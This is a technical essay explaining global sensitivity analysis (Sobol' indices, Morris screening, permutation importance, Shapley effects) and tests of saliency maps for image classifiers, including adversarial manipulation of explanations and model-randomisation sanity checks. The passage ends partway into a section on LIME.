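The first-order index of $x_3$ is 0 and its total index is 0.24 because $x_3$ affects the output only by interacting with $x_1$. It sets the amplitude of the $\sin x_1$ term, which is 1 when $x_3=0$ and 10.7 when $x_3=\pm\pi$. Moving $x_3$ away from 0 raises the output when $\sin x_1$ is positive and lowers it by as much when $\sin x_1$ is negative, so its average effect is zero. An input is safe to fix only if its total index is close to zero, so fixing $x_3$ because its first-order index is zero would be a serious mistake.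 Fixing it at 0 cuts the output's variance from 13.8 to 6.6, and fixing it at π raises the variance to 63.8.

### Estimating the indices

Most models are too complicated for exact calculation, so analysts estimate the indices by running the model on random inputs:

1. Draw $N$ random rows of inputs, called A, and another $N$ rows, called B.
2. For each input $i$, make a copy of A that takes its values of $x_i$ from B.
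3. Run the model on A, on B and on every copy.

A row of A and its copy differ only in $x_i$. The difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of one draw, so half the average squared difference between their outputs estimates the variance due to $x_i$ with the other inputs held still:

$$T_i\approx\frac{1}{2NV}\sum_{j=1}^N\big(f(A_j)-f(A_j^{(i)})\big)^2$$

A copied row and the matching row of B have only $x_i$ in common, so the covariance of their outputs estimates $V_i$. With $d$ inputs, the whole procedure takes $N(d+2)$ runs, so OpenTURNS needs 5,000 runs for three inputs and $N=1{,}000$. These take seconds if the model is a formula, but about seven months if each run is an hour-long simulation.

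The estimates vary from sample to sample. *Sobol' analysis*, a manual page for the engineering library GEMSEO, shows estimates for what appears to be the Ishigami function, with the sample setting at 10,000. The estimated total index is 0.50 for $x_1$ and 0.47 for $x_2$, a gap of 0.03 instead of the true 0.12. The estimated first-order index of $x_2$ is 0.49, higher than its total index, which is impossible for the exact values. An analyst who ranks inputs by estimated indices should therefore repeat or bootstrap the calculation before trusting a small difference.

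Screening methods need fewer runs. Max Morris's 1991 method picks a random starting point, moves one input by a fixed step and divides the change in output by the step size to estimate that input's effect. Moving each of $d$ inputs in turn takes $d+1$ runs, so 50 starting points for the Ishigami function, which has three inputs, take 200 runs. Sadeghi and Matwin (2024), in *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods and a Comparative Case Study*, describe a later version that averages the absolute values of these effects so that positive and negative ones do not cancel. That version is necessary for the Ishigami function because the derivative with respect to each input averages exactly zero over the full range. A high standard deviation of the effects indicates curvature or interactions.

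Another cheap measure is the average squared derivative over the whole range, $\nu_i=E[(\partial f/\partial x_i)^2]$. As Duan and Ökten (2023), in *Derivative-Based Shapley Value for Global Sensitivity Analysis and Machine Learning Explainability*, explain, it puts a ceiling on the total index. For inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1,

$$T_i\le\frac{\nu_i}{\pi^2V}$$

Widening the input range to $[-\pi, \pi]$ changes the factor $1/\pi^2$ to 4. For the Ishigami function, $\nu$ is 7.7 for $x_1$, 24.5 for $x_2$ and 11.0 for $x_3$, so the ceilings on their total indices are 2.2, 7.1 and 3.2. These ceilings are useless because no total index can exceed 1, and they rank $x_1$ last although its total index is the highest. A very small average squared derivative shows that an input is unimportant, but a large one may only mean that the output oscillates rapidly as that input changes.

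Sadeghi and Matwin compared several of these methods on a network that identified 99 per cent of handwritten digits correctly. They ranked the 784 pixels with each method and then tried to classify the digits from the highest-ranked pixels. Morris's scores and the total Sobol' index picked out the most useful pixels, while the average squared derivative gave inconsistent results.

Engineers also reduce the computation by fitting a fast approximation, called a surrogate model, to a limited number of simulations and sampling from the surrogate instead. The indices then describe the surrogate, and Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) warn in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* that surrogates add their own assumptions and uncertainty.

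### Changing one input at a time

Many modellers still move one input at a time to its minimum and maximum while holding the others at standard values. On the Ishigami function, starting from the origin, all six of these runs give an output of exactly zero, as does the origin itself. The output therefore appears constant, although it ranges from −10.7 to 17.7. Sweeping each input through all its values would reveal the effects of $x_1$ and $x_2$, but not of $x_3$, because $\sin x_1$ stays at zero while $x_3$ varies.

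*Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) gives a geometric argument against varying one input at a time. If the possible inputs form a cube and the analysis starts from its centre, this method can reach the middles of the faces but never the corners. Every point tested therefore lies within the sphere that just fits inside the cube. That sphere fills about half of the cube with three inputs, but only 0.25 per cent with ten.

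The percentage is a little misleading, since a thousand random points also leave nearly all of a ten-dimensional cube empty. More fundamentally, the method never changes two inputs together, so it cannot detect an interaction however many runs it uses. Morris's method also changes one input per step, but from many starting points, and Saltelli and colleagues classify it as a global method.

They then reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 2012 to 2017 in 19 subject areas. Of these, 34 per cent used one-at-a-time methods, 41 per cent used global methods, and 25 per cent had an unclear method or no sensitivity analysis. The abstract, however, gives 42 per cent as the share that failed to explore the inputs properly. That figure probably comes from a table in the 2017 preprint, which classes 42 per cent of the analyses as one-at-a-time and 58 per cent as global, with no category for unclear cases.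 Both 34 and 42 per cent are far below the 96 per cent that UAB's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016) attributed to Saltelli.

One-at-a-time analysis is adequate for a linear model because its derivatives are the same everywhere. But the reviewers could confirm that the model was linear in only about 7 per cent of the papers, and 61 per cent used clearly nonlinear models. More than 70 per cent of the papers in immunology and microbiology used global methods, compared with only about 10 per cent in pharmacology and toxicology.

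Saltelli and colleagues suggest several reasons why the practice persists. Its results are easy to interpret, because any change in the output must come from the one input that moved. Changing many inputs together is also more likely to crash a model, although these crashes can reveal programming errors. A less defensible reason is that a proper analysis may produce an embarrassingly wide range of results. For example, a cost-benefit study may show that both large gains and large losses are possible.

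### Permutation importance is a Sobol' index

The shuffling in permutation importance does the same thing as swapping $x_i$ between samples A and B. Suppose the outcome is $Y=m(X)+\text{noise}$, the model is the true regression function $m$, and the loss is the squared error. Before shuffling, the average loss is the variance of the noise. Afterwards the prediction uses an independent value of $x_i$, and if the inputs are independent of one another, the average loss rises by

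$$E\big[(m(X)-m(X'))^2\big]=2\,V\,T_i$$

where $X'$ is the row with its new $x_i$. Permutation importance is therefore twice the output variance times the total index.

For the Ishigami function, shuffling raises the mean squared error by 15.4 for $x_1$, 12.3 for $x_2$ and 6.7 for $x_3$. The figure for $x_1$ exceeds the output's total variance, so the exact formula with $x_1$ shuffled predicts worse than always guessing the mean. This happens because shuffling replaces the right value with a wrong one rather than only removing it, which also explains the factor of 2.

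Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, prove that permutation importance in random forests approaches these values as the sample grows, under certain conditions on the trees and the data. They credit the identity to an earlier thesis by Gregorutti. They also found that popular software packages compute permutation importance in three ways. Two approach $2VT_i$. The third shuffles separately for each tree, averages the trees' predictions before measuring the loss, and approaches $VT_i$. With independent inputs, this halves every score but doesn't change the ranking.

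The link went unnoticed for a long time because the two fields developed separately. Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) argue in *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis* that interpreting a machine-learning model is a form of sensitivity analysis, and that machine-learning researchers have reinvented some of its methods. The decomposition behind Sobol' indices, for example, goes back to Wassily Hoeffding in 1948.

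In an early application to image classifiers, *Look at the Variance!*, Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) divided a picture into regions and gave each region a random number between 0 and 1 that controlled how far it faded towards a plain background. They ran the network on many versions of the picture and computed Sobol' indices for the regions. In a picture of a lynx, the tips of the ears had a high total index but a low first-order index, because they affected the prediction only when an eye was visible. Covering one region at a time could miss this combination. Fel and colleagues report explanations as good as or better than those of comparable methods, with half as many runs of the network.

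Their design also avoids the problem that neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated. The experimenters draw the fading levels independently, so the variance divides into separate parts. However, the network must classify partly faded pictures, which are unlike ordinary photographs.

### Correlated inputs

An analyst working with data on bank customers or patients cannot make the inputs independent. The table shows how each input's scores change as the correlation between the inputs rises from 0 to 0.9 in the model $Y=x_1+x_2$, where both inputs follow a normal distribution with variance 1.

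| Score of either input | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Total index | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Permutation importance | 2 | 2 |
| Explained variance lost by refitting without it | 1 | 0.19 |

When two inputs have a correlation of 0.9, each nearly determines the other. Each has a high first-order index because it explains almost all of the output variance alone, and a low total index because it adds almost nothing once the other is known. The total index is now smaller than the first-order index, so it can no longer be the first-order index plus interactions. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to covariances between the parts of the function, which can't be assigned to any single input.

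The identity with permutation importance also fails, because twice the variance times the total index is now 0.38, while permutation importance is still 2. Bénard and colleagues split the limit of permutation importance into three terms, which in this example are 0.19, 1 and 0.81. The first is the variance that cannot be explained without the input. The second is the variance the input would account for if it were independent of the other input. The third arises because shuffling breaks the correlation and so shifts the average prediction, and it has no clear interpretation as importance. Shuffling can also create combinations of inputs that never occur in the data used to fit the model, such as a newborn who weighs 80 kilograms.

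The appropriate score depends on the purpose. Bénard and colleagues recommend the total index for choosing a small set of variables that predicts well, because it shows that one of two near-duplicates can be dropped. Their method for estimating it in random forests, Sobol-MDA, ignores a tree's splits on the variable instead of shuffling the variable's values. Both near-duplicates score close to zero, and dropping both would ruin the model, so the analyst has to recompute the scores after dropping one. An expert who wants to know every variable related to the outcome needs a score that keeps both.

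### Shapley effects

For that second purpose, Bénard and colleagues favour the Shapley effect, which Art Owen brought into sensitivity analysis in 2014. Write $v(u)=\mathrm{Var}(E[Y\mid x_u])$ for the variance that a set of inputs $u$ explains. As with Shapley values for predictions, average the increase from adding $x_i$ over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i=\frac1d\sum_{u\not\ni i}\binom{d-1}{|u|}^{-1}\big(v(u\cup\{i\})-v(u)\big)$$

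Dividing these amounts by $V$ gives shares that add up to 1 even when the inputs are correlated. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, whichever input comes first explains 0.95 of $V$ and the other adds 0.05, so each input's average share is 0.5.

With independent inputs, the Shapley effect divides each interaction equally among the inputs involved. For the Ishigami function, the shares are 0.436 for $x_1$, 0.442 for $x_2$ and 0.122 for $x_3$. This puts $x_2$ slightly above $x_1$, whereas the total index puts $x_1$ well above $x_2$. Neither ranking is affected by sampling error, so the order of the top two depends only on how much of the interaction each measure assigns to $x_1$.

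Duan and Ökten list four conditions, and only this formula satisfies all of them. The amounts add up to the whole, an input that never adds anything gets zero, interchangeable inputs get equal amounts, and the amounts for a sum of two importance measures are the sums of the amounts for each measure. The formula also takes a lot of computation, because the number of sets doubles with each extra input, from 8 for three inputs to about a billion for thirty. Duan and Ökten offer a version based on derivatives whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of inputs, but it divides up average products of derivatives instead of the variance.

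The main objection is that an input can get credit even if the model does not use it. Suppose a bank's formula depends only on income, and income has a correlation of 0.9 with years of employment. Years of employment alone explains 0.81 of the variance in the bank's scores, but it adds nothing once income is known. Its Shapley effect is the average of 0.81 and 0, which is 0.405, against 0.595 for income. The condition that inputs that never add anything get no credit does not prevent this, because years of employment adds something when it comes first. Fumagalli and colleagues show the same problem in a linear model, where an input with a coefficient of zero still gets credit if it is correlated with one the model uses. Duan and Ökten also mention that Kumar and colleagues questioned in 2020 how well SHAP explains a model.

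A share of 0.405 is reasonable for someone who wants to know which facts about a customer help predict the bank's decision, but it would badly mislead an auditor who wants to know which facts the formula uses. Even for prediction, dividing the shared variance equally is a convention. If longer employment raises people's income, one could argue for assigning all of the shared variance to years of employment, but the correlation would be the same if income influenced employment instead.

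## Saliency maps tested by changing the image and by scrambling the model

The derivatives of the Ishigami function are correct at every point, but they rank its three inputs differently at different points. A gradient saliency map lists the same kind of derivatives for an image classifier, which may have 150,528 inputs (224 by 224 pixels in three colours). One way to test such a map is to change the image imperceptibly and see whether the map stays the same. Another is to replace the trained network's weights with random numbers and see whether the map changes, as it should if it explains what the network learned.

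### Small changes to the image

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, treat the first test as an optimisation problem. Write $I(x)$ for the map of image $x$, and look for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_\delta\; D\big(I(x),I(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon,\quad \text{label}(x+\delta)=\text{label}(x)$$

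$D$ measures how different the two maps are. The first condition limits the change in each pixel value to $\varepsilon$, and the second keeps the network's predicted label the same.

The study, which a conference published in 2019, used 512 ImageNet photographs that a small convolutional network classified correctly. It tested three kinds of map:

- Gradient: the absolute value of each derivative, scaled so that the whole map adds up to 1.
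- Integrated gradients: the average gradient along a straight line from a reference image to the photograph, multiplied by the difference between the two images.
- DeepLIFT: a method that compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference image and passes the differences back to the pixels.

For the random changes, the experimenters randomly added or subtracted $\varepsilon$ at each pixel. For the directed changes, they took up to 300 small steps, each of which made the map differ more from the original. Some directed changes lowered the scores of the top pixels, some moved the map's centre of mass, and some concentrated the scores in a region chosen beforehand.

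After random changes of size 8, about 3 per cent of the usual brightness range of 0 to 255, the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels overlapped with the original 1,000 by less than 30 per cent on average for all three methods. Two random sets of 1,000 pixels from a 224-by-224 image would share about 2 per cent. Directed changes altered the maps far more, though integrated gradients changed least. One attack on a photograph of a trailer truck moved the highlighted area to a cloud above the truck, but the network still recognised the truck.

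The overlap figure understates how stable the maps would look to a viewer. Ghorbani and colleagues report in an appendix that random changes did not substantially alter the maps' overall shape. A pixel can replace its neighbour in the top 1,000 while the same object stays highlighted. The random test is therefore a reason not to interpret single pixels, while the directed test shows that someone who controls the image can move the whole highlighted region.

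Ghorbani and colleagues also attacked the influence scores of training examples. They trained the last layer of a large image network on 1,000 photographs of roses and sunflowers and tested it on 200 others. After a single directed step of size 8, on average only two of the five most influential training images remained in the top five, and the influence scores before and after were essentially uncorrelated. Random changes of about size 10 lowered the rank correlation only to 0.8. In one case, the network became more confident in its correct classification of a sunflower, while the most influential training images changed from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses.

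### Why the number of pixels matters

Let $S(x)$ be the network's score for the predicted label, so that the gradient map is $\nabla S(x)$. The input Hessian $H$ contains the rate at which each entry of this map changes with each pixel. For a small $\delta$,

$$\nabla S(x+\delta)-\nabla S(x)\approx H\delta$$

A linear model has $H=0$, and its map is the same for every image. The simplest model whose map can change is $S=q(w\cdot x)$, where $q$ is a curved function of one weighted sum. Its map is $q'(w\cdot x)\,w$, and the perturbation changes every entry by the same proportion:

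$$\frac{q''(w\cdot x)}{q'(w\cdot x)}\;w\cdot\delta$$

$w\cdot\delta$ is largest when each pixel moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, which gives $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. If the $d$ weights are equal in size and their squares add up to 1, each has size $1/\sqrt d$, and $w\cdot\delta=\varepsilon\sqrt d$. With pixel changes of 0.01, that is 0.1 for 100 inputs, 0.55 for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 picture, and about 3.9 for 150,528 inputs. Changes too small to see in any one pixel therefore add up to more when there are more inputs. As this would suggest, Ghorbani and colleagues found maps for CIFAR-10 harder to disturb than maps for ImageNet.

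However, this model cannot explain a change in the pixels' ranking. If every entry grows or shrinks by the same proportion, the pixels keep their order, and a map scaled to add up to 1 does not change. The highlighted region can move only if the model has at least two features.

Suppose feature $a=u\cdot x$ uses only the top half of the image and feature $b=v\cdot x$ only the bottom half. Within its half, each feature has weights of equal size, some positive and some negative, whose squares sum to 1. Let the score be $S=(a^2+b^2)/2$, so the map is $a\,u+b\,v$. An image with $a=1$ and $b=0$ has the same score, ½, as one with $a=0$ and $b=1$, but the first image's map lies entirely in the top half and the second's entirely in the bottom half. Each pixel has to change by $\sqrt{2/d}$ to turn one image into the other. That is 0.14 for $d=100$ inputs but only 0.0036 for $d=150{,}528$, which is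 less than one step on a scale of 256 brightness levels.

### Curvature and smoothing

Most image networks use the ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. A ReLU network is linear in patches, so its input Hessian is zero almost everywhere, and its gradient changes only when the image crosses from one patch to another. An attack that follows derivatives needs a slope to climb. Attackers therefore use a rounded version of the ReLU while they search, and test the finished image on the original network:

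$$\text{softplus}_\beta(t)=\frac1\beta\log\big(1+e^{\beta t}\big)$$

A large $\beta$ gives a sharp bend and a small one a gentle curve.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) used this technique in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* to make maps match a target of their choice. They minimised the distance between the map and the target, plus a penalty for any change in the network's outputs, which is a stricter condition than keeping the label. They attacked 100 images for each of six explanation methods. They gave a picture of a dog the map of a cat, and gave another picture a map that spelled out that it was manipulated. No classifications changed, and the outputs typically changed by about 0.001.

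Their explanation is geometric. All the images with the same output form a surface, and the gradient at any point is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short walk along it turns the gradient a long way. (In the example with two features, the surfaces are circles in $a$ and $b$, and the walk is a quarter turn.) For a softplus network whose gradient stays away from zero, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

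$$\lVert n(x)-n(x')\rVert\;\le\;|\lambda_{\max}|\,\ell(x,x')\;\le\;\beta\,C\,\ell(x,x')$$

where $n$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of the surface nearby, $\ell$ is the length of the shortest path along it, and $C$ depends on the network's weights.

One remedy is to leave the predictions to the original network but compute the map from a copy with a small $\beta$. An older method, SmoothGrad, averages the maps of noisy copies of the image, typically 10 to 50 of them. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the two methods are equivalent for a network with one layer and a particular noise distribution, and found that their maps look similar for deeper networks. Either method could recover the original map from a manipulated image, and both were harder to fool when the attack targeted the smoothed map itself.

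Smoothing helps when the gradient fluctuates around a steady average, but it has no effect in the two-feature example. The map $a\,u+b\,v$ changes at a constant rate, so its average over symmetric noise equals its value at the centre.

### Max-sensitivity and the constant map

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, turned stability under small changes into a number. For a map $\Phi(f,x)$ of model $f$ at input $x$, max-sensitivity is the largest change within a distance $r$:

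$$\text{SENS}_{\max}=\max_{\lVert y-x\rVert\le r}\lVert\Phi(f,y)-\Phi(f,x)\rVert$$

In practice they estimate it by sampling nearby inputs, which can miss the worst one. An estimate from a few random samples is therefore closer to Ghorbani and colleagues' random test than to their directed one.

A constant map, such as one that highlights the middle of every photograph regardless of the network, has a max-sensitivity of zero. It would often look convincing because people usually put the subject in the middle, but it tells us no more about the model than a procedure that names income as the top variable for every applicant.

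To rule out such maps, Yeh and colleagues pair max-sensitivity with infidelity, a measure of how well the map forecasts what larger changes do to the output:

$$\text{INFD}=E_I\Big[\big(I\cdot\Phi(f,x)-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $I$ is a random change to the image, such as blanking out a square patch. The dot product is the fall in output predicted from the map, and the other term is the actual fall. The table shows how SmoothGrad changed both measures. Lower values are better for both, but infidelity can be compared only within a row.

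| Map and data | Max-sensitivity | After smoothing | Infidelity | After smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, MNIST | 0.86 | 0.23 | 4.12 | 1.84 |
| Gradient × image, MNIST | 0.56 | 0.28 | 2.38 | 1.89 |
| Gradient × image, CIFAR-10 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 13.94 |
| Gradient × image, ImageNet | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

Smoothing never increased infidelity, so a map can become more stable without becoming less faithful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) instead places the trade-off between fidelity to the model at one point and fidelity averaged over a neighbourhood. Smoothing a gradient makes it a worse estimate of the derivative at the image but a better guide to how the model behaves nearby.

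Yeh and colleagues also tested whether maps with lower infidelity are more useful to people. They placed a picture of a bird or a frog next to a caption and trained one network to rely on the picture and another to rely on the caption. Sixteen people tried to tell from a map which half a network was using. They were right 47 per cent of the time with the gradient, 50 per cent with the smoothed gradient and 53 per cent with integrated gradients, about the same as guessing. With the map that minimised infidelity, they were right 88 per cent of the time. That map had an advantage, because its designers had defined infidelity by removing one half of the image or the other. The smoothed gradient had lower infidelity than the plain gradient, but people still could not use it to identify the right half.

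Infidelity is measured in squared units of the network's output, so it depends on how large the outputs are. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, computed it for integrated gradients on ten images. When they replaced the network's top layer with random weights, infidelity fell from 2.84 to 0.06, probably because the outputs shrank. When they also randomised lower layers, it rose into the millions. Max-sensitivity was 0.29 for the trained network and 0.32 for one with every layer randomised, so the maps were almost as stable for a network that had learned nothing.

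### Scrambling the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests that a constant map cannot pass. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the map at each stage with the original. They also randomised each layer separately, leaving the others intact. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. They point out that if a map stays the same when diagnoses are assigned to CT scans at random, it cannot explain how the scans relate to the correct diagnoses.

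The experiments used a large network trained on ImageNet and smaller ones trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The table summarises the results of randomising the weights.

| Method | How it works | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Derivative of the score with respect to each pixel | Map changes |
| GradCAM | Uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to weight that layer's activity | Map changes |
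| Guided backpropagation | Computes the gradient but discards negative values at each ReLU on the way back | Almost no change |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the two previous maps | Almost no change |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Multiply gradients by the image or its difference from a reference | Signs change, but the object's outline remains |

Guided backpropagation was popular partly because its maps are unusually clean. Adebayo and colleagues found that these maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a classical program that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained model. They traced the resemblance to the architecture by analysing a network with one convolutional layer. In that network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. The pattern of active units stays the same across a uniform area and changes at an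 edge, so edges stand out even if the filter is random. An untrained network would produce the same outline of a bird that a viewer may take as evidence that a trained network recognised the bird.

The two kinds of test detect opposite failures. A constant map is perfectly stable when the image changes, but it fails the scrambling test because it also stays the same when the network changes. Random noise generated anew for each map passes the scrambling test but fails the image test, because it changes even when the same image is used again. A map can pass both tests and still be unfaithful. For example, an inverted gradient map does exactly as well as the original on both tests, even though it highlights the wrong pixels.

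### Objections to the randomisation test

An earlier, shorter version of the work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), reported more generally that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, objected in *A Note about* (2018) that the comparison ignored whether scores were positive or negative and included pixels whose scores could not change. With a black reference image, integrated gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero, whatever the network's weights. Nearly 80 per cent of a typical MNIST image is black, so any two maps agree on most of their pixels.

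When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the rank correlation fell to zero as they randomised the network. When they dropped the signs and left out the black pixels, it levelled off at about 0.4. They got almost the same figure, 0.42, by multiplying the image by two unrelated sets of random numbers, so the remaining agreement came from the image. Later experiments by Kokhlikyan and colleagues support this explanation. When they didn't multiply by the image, integrated gradients changed visibly with the weights. On a text classifier, it changed with or without this multiplication, probably because positive and negative values cancel when the method adds up the scores for each word.

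The later version reports results with and without the signs of the scores, so its conclusion about integrated gradients is mixed. Scrambling the model changes the scores, but a person looking at the map may not notice. This is a fair criticism of how people display the maps rather than of the scores themselves.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised the more serious objection that the test can penalise good maps. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that passes a prediction's score back through the layers in proportion to each unit's contribution, do badly on the test, which randomises the model's weights. Yet both clearly outperformed the gradient and integrated gradients at identifying the image regions that most changed the prediction when replaced by a blurred copy. Binder and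 colleagues give two reasons for the conflict.

One problem with the scrambling test is that noise looks like sensitivity to the model. The test often compares maps by structural similarity, which depends on how two images vary together, patch by patch. Two unrelated noisy maps have a similarity near zero, which is the best possible result. Gradients of ReLU networks behave much like noise, so they may pass the test for that reason alone.

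The other objection is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, and a faithful map must give the lake a low score both before and after randomisation. Some networks have skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged. Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a 34-layer network of this kind and found that its outputs stayed clearly correlated with the originals. A map that changed completely would then exaggerate the change in the network. This objection no longer applies once every layer is random, and Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation maps were almost unchanged even then.

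The choice of images also affects the test's result. In MNIST the digit is the only thing in the picture, so a trained and a random network could both reasonably highlight it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore designed tasks in which the correct map differs from the obvious one. For example, they put two ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a certain group. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for a random one, so it passed, as did the plain gradient. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods. Their result shows that guided backpropagation depends on the weights in some tasks, but a medical scan has no second picture that would let a radiologist tell when it doesn't.

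A method can also pass after a small modification. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) computes maps for all the possible labels, compares them at each pixel and sets some scores to zero, after which both gradient × input and LRP pass. The result can also depend on how similarity is measured. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), randomising the last three layers of a network left one method's maps with a rank correlation of about 1.00, which means failure, while structural similarity fell to between 0.45 and 0.56. That paper uses the test only as a complementary diagnostic. This seems right, because a lower similarity score is poor evidence that one method is better than another, although near-perfect agreement after every layer is randomised is good evidence against a map.

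### Is the map or the network at fault?

Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient method still correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both the original image and the attacked one, so they attribute the difference between the maps to the network. *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers* (2026) is similarly cautious, treating a low correlation between its maps of clean and attacked images as sensitivity to that attack and not as evidence of unfaithfulness.

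Whether this defence is enough depends on why the map changes. In the two-feature example, the network switches from using the top half of the image to using the bottom half. Blacking out the top half removes the first image's entire score but none of the second's, so a map that stayed the same would be wrong.

If the score is $S=x_1+0.01\sin(1000x_2)$, with both inputs between 0 and 1, its derivatives at $x_2=0$ are 1 and 10, so $x_2$ appears ten times as important as $x_1$. Moving $x_2$ by about 0.0016 reduces its derivative to zero. Yet $x_2$ can never change the score by more than 0.02, while $x_1$ can change it by 1. Both maps give the correct derivatives, but the first is useless for judging which input matters. Averaging the derivatives over a little noise in the inputs removes the sine term's contribution and leaves the derivative of 1 for $x_1$.

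Nobody knows how much of the noise in real maps is of each kind. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) says it is uncertain whether the noise reflects something the network learned or a limitation of the method, and smooths it away using about 50 noisy copies of each image. Smoothing is reasonable for display, but it assumes that the noise is a ripple.

The best evidence that the network is responsible for noisy maps comes from changing how it learns. Adversarial training uses images altered to make the network fail, so that it learns to resist such changes. The gradient of a network trained this way is usually much cleaner than that of an ordinary one, although the formula for the map is the same. In *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) explain part of this with a linear classifier that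 has no constant term. For this classifier, the distance from an image to the nearest image it labels differently equals the alignment between the image and the map, a measure of how closely they resemble each other. They also used a penalty on large gradients to train ImageNet networks with different degrees of robustness, and found that the median alignment rose with the median robustness. However, resemblance to the image is weak evidence that a map is faithful, since an edge detector's output resembles the image too.

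Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, explain why these maps concentrate on few pixels. To a first approximation, the most that pixel changes of size $\varepsilon$ can raise a score is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, the same sum as in the calculation with $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. A network that resists such changes must therefore keep this sum small, and penalizing a sum of absolute values tends to push many entries to zero. Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for two-layer networks. As the data and the width of the network grow and the attacks shrink at suitable rates, training selects, among the most accurate classifiers, one that balances a small average sum against low complexity. The theorem does not cover deeper networks, but their experiments on such networks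 show the same pattern.

Etmann and colleagues note that retraining lowers accuracy. The cleaner map also describes the new network, so it does not help explain a decision the old one made. According to *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), adversarial training makes maps more stable when noise is added to the image but can make them less stable relative to the network's outputs, so a map may fluctuate even when the outputs hardly change.

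An analyst with a fixed network can try to separate the two cases by making larger changes, such as covering a region and measuring the fall in the score, a method called occlusion. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) rated occlusion the most faithful of 13 methods across four document-reading models and judged one version of the infidelity metric unreliable. Occlusion probably has an advantage in such comparisons, because many tests of faithfulness also replace parts of the input. Its results depend on the size of the regions, what replaces them, and whether the analyst tracks the predicted class or the true one, according to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast MRI.

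For someone worried about tampering, it matters less which side is at fault. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) extends the attacks to models that combine images and text, using imperceptible changes that work across several architectures and explanation methods. One possible defence is a guarantee for each pixel. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) treats a map as a classification of every pixel and gives each pixel the class that is most probable when random noise is added to the image. If that class is sufficiently more probable than the others, no change to the image below a calculable size can alter it. The guarantee covers only changes to the image, so a map that was the same for every image would satisfy it perfectly.

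## LIME and SHAP on tabular data: running the explainer again and retraining the model

Analysts often use LIME or SHAP for tabular data such as loan applications or patient records, because both only require running the model on altered copies of a case. They therefore work on random forests, where gradient maps are useless because predictions are flat almost everywhere and jump at thresholds. Both methods usually generate the copies at random, so two runs on the same case and model can give different scores. Any test that changes the case or the training data has to separate the effect of that change from this noise.

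### A line fitted around one applicant

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. To explain one applicant's predicted probability of default, an analyst takes these steps:

1. Draw a few thousand altered copies of the applicant's record.
2. Run the model $f$ on each copy $z$.
3. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance $D$ from the applicant $x$.
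4. Fit a linear model $g$ to the predictions and read its coefficients as importance scores.

The linear model minimises

$$\sum_z e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2$$

plus a penalty that keeps the list of variables short. The kernel width $\sigma$ sets how far away a copy can be and still count.

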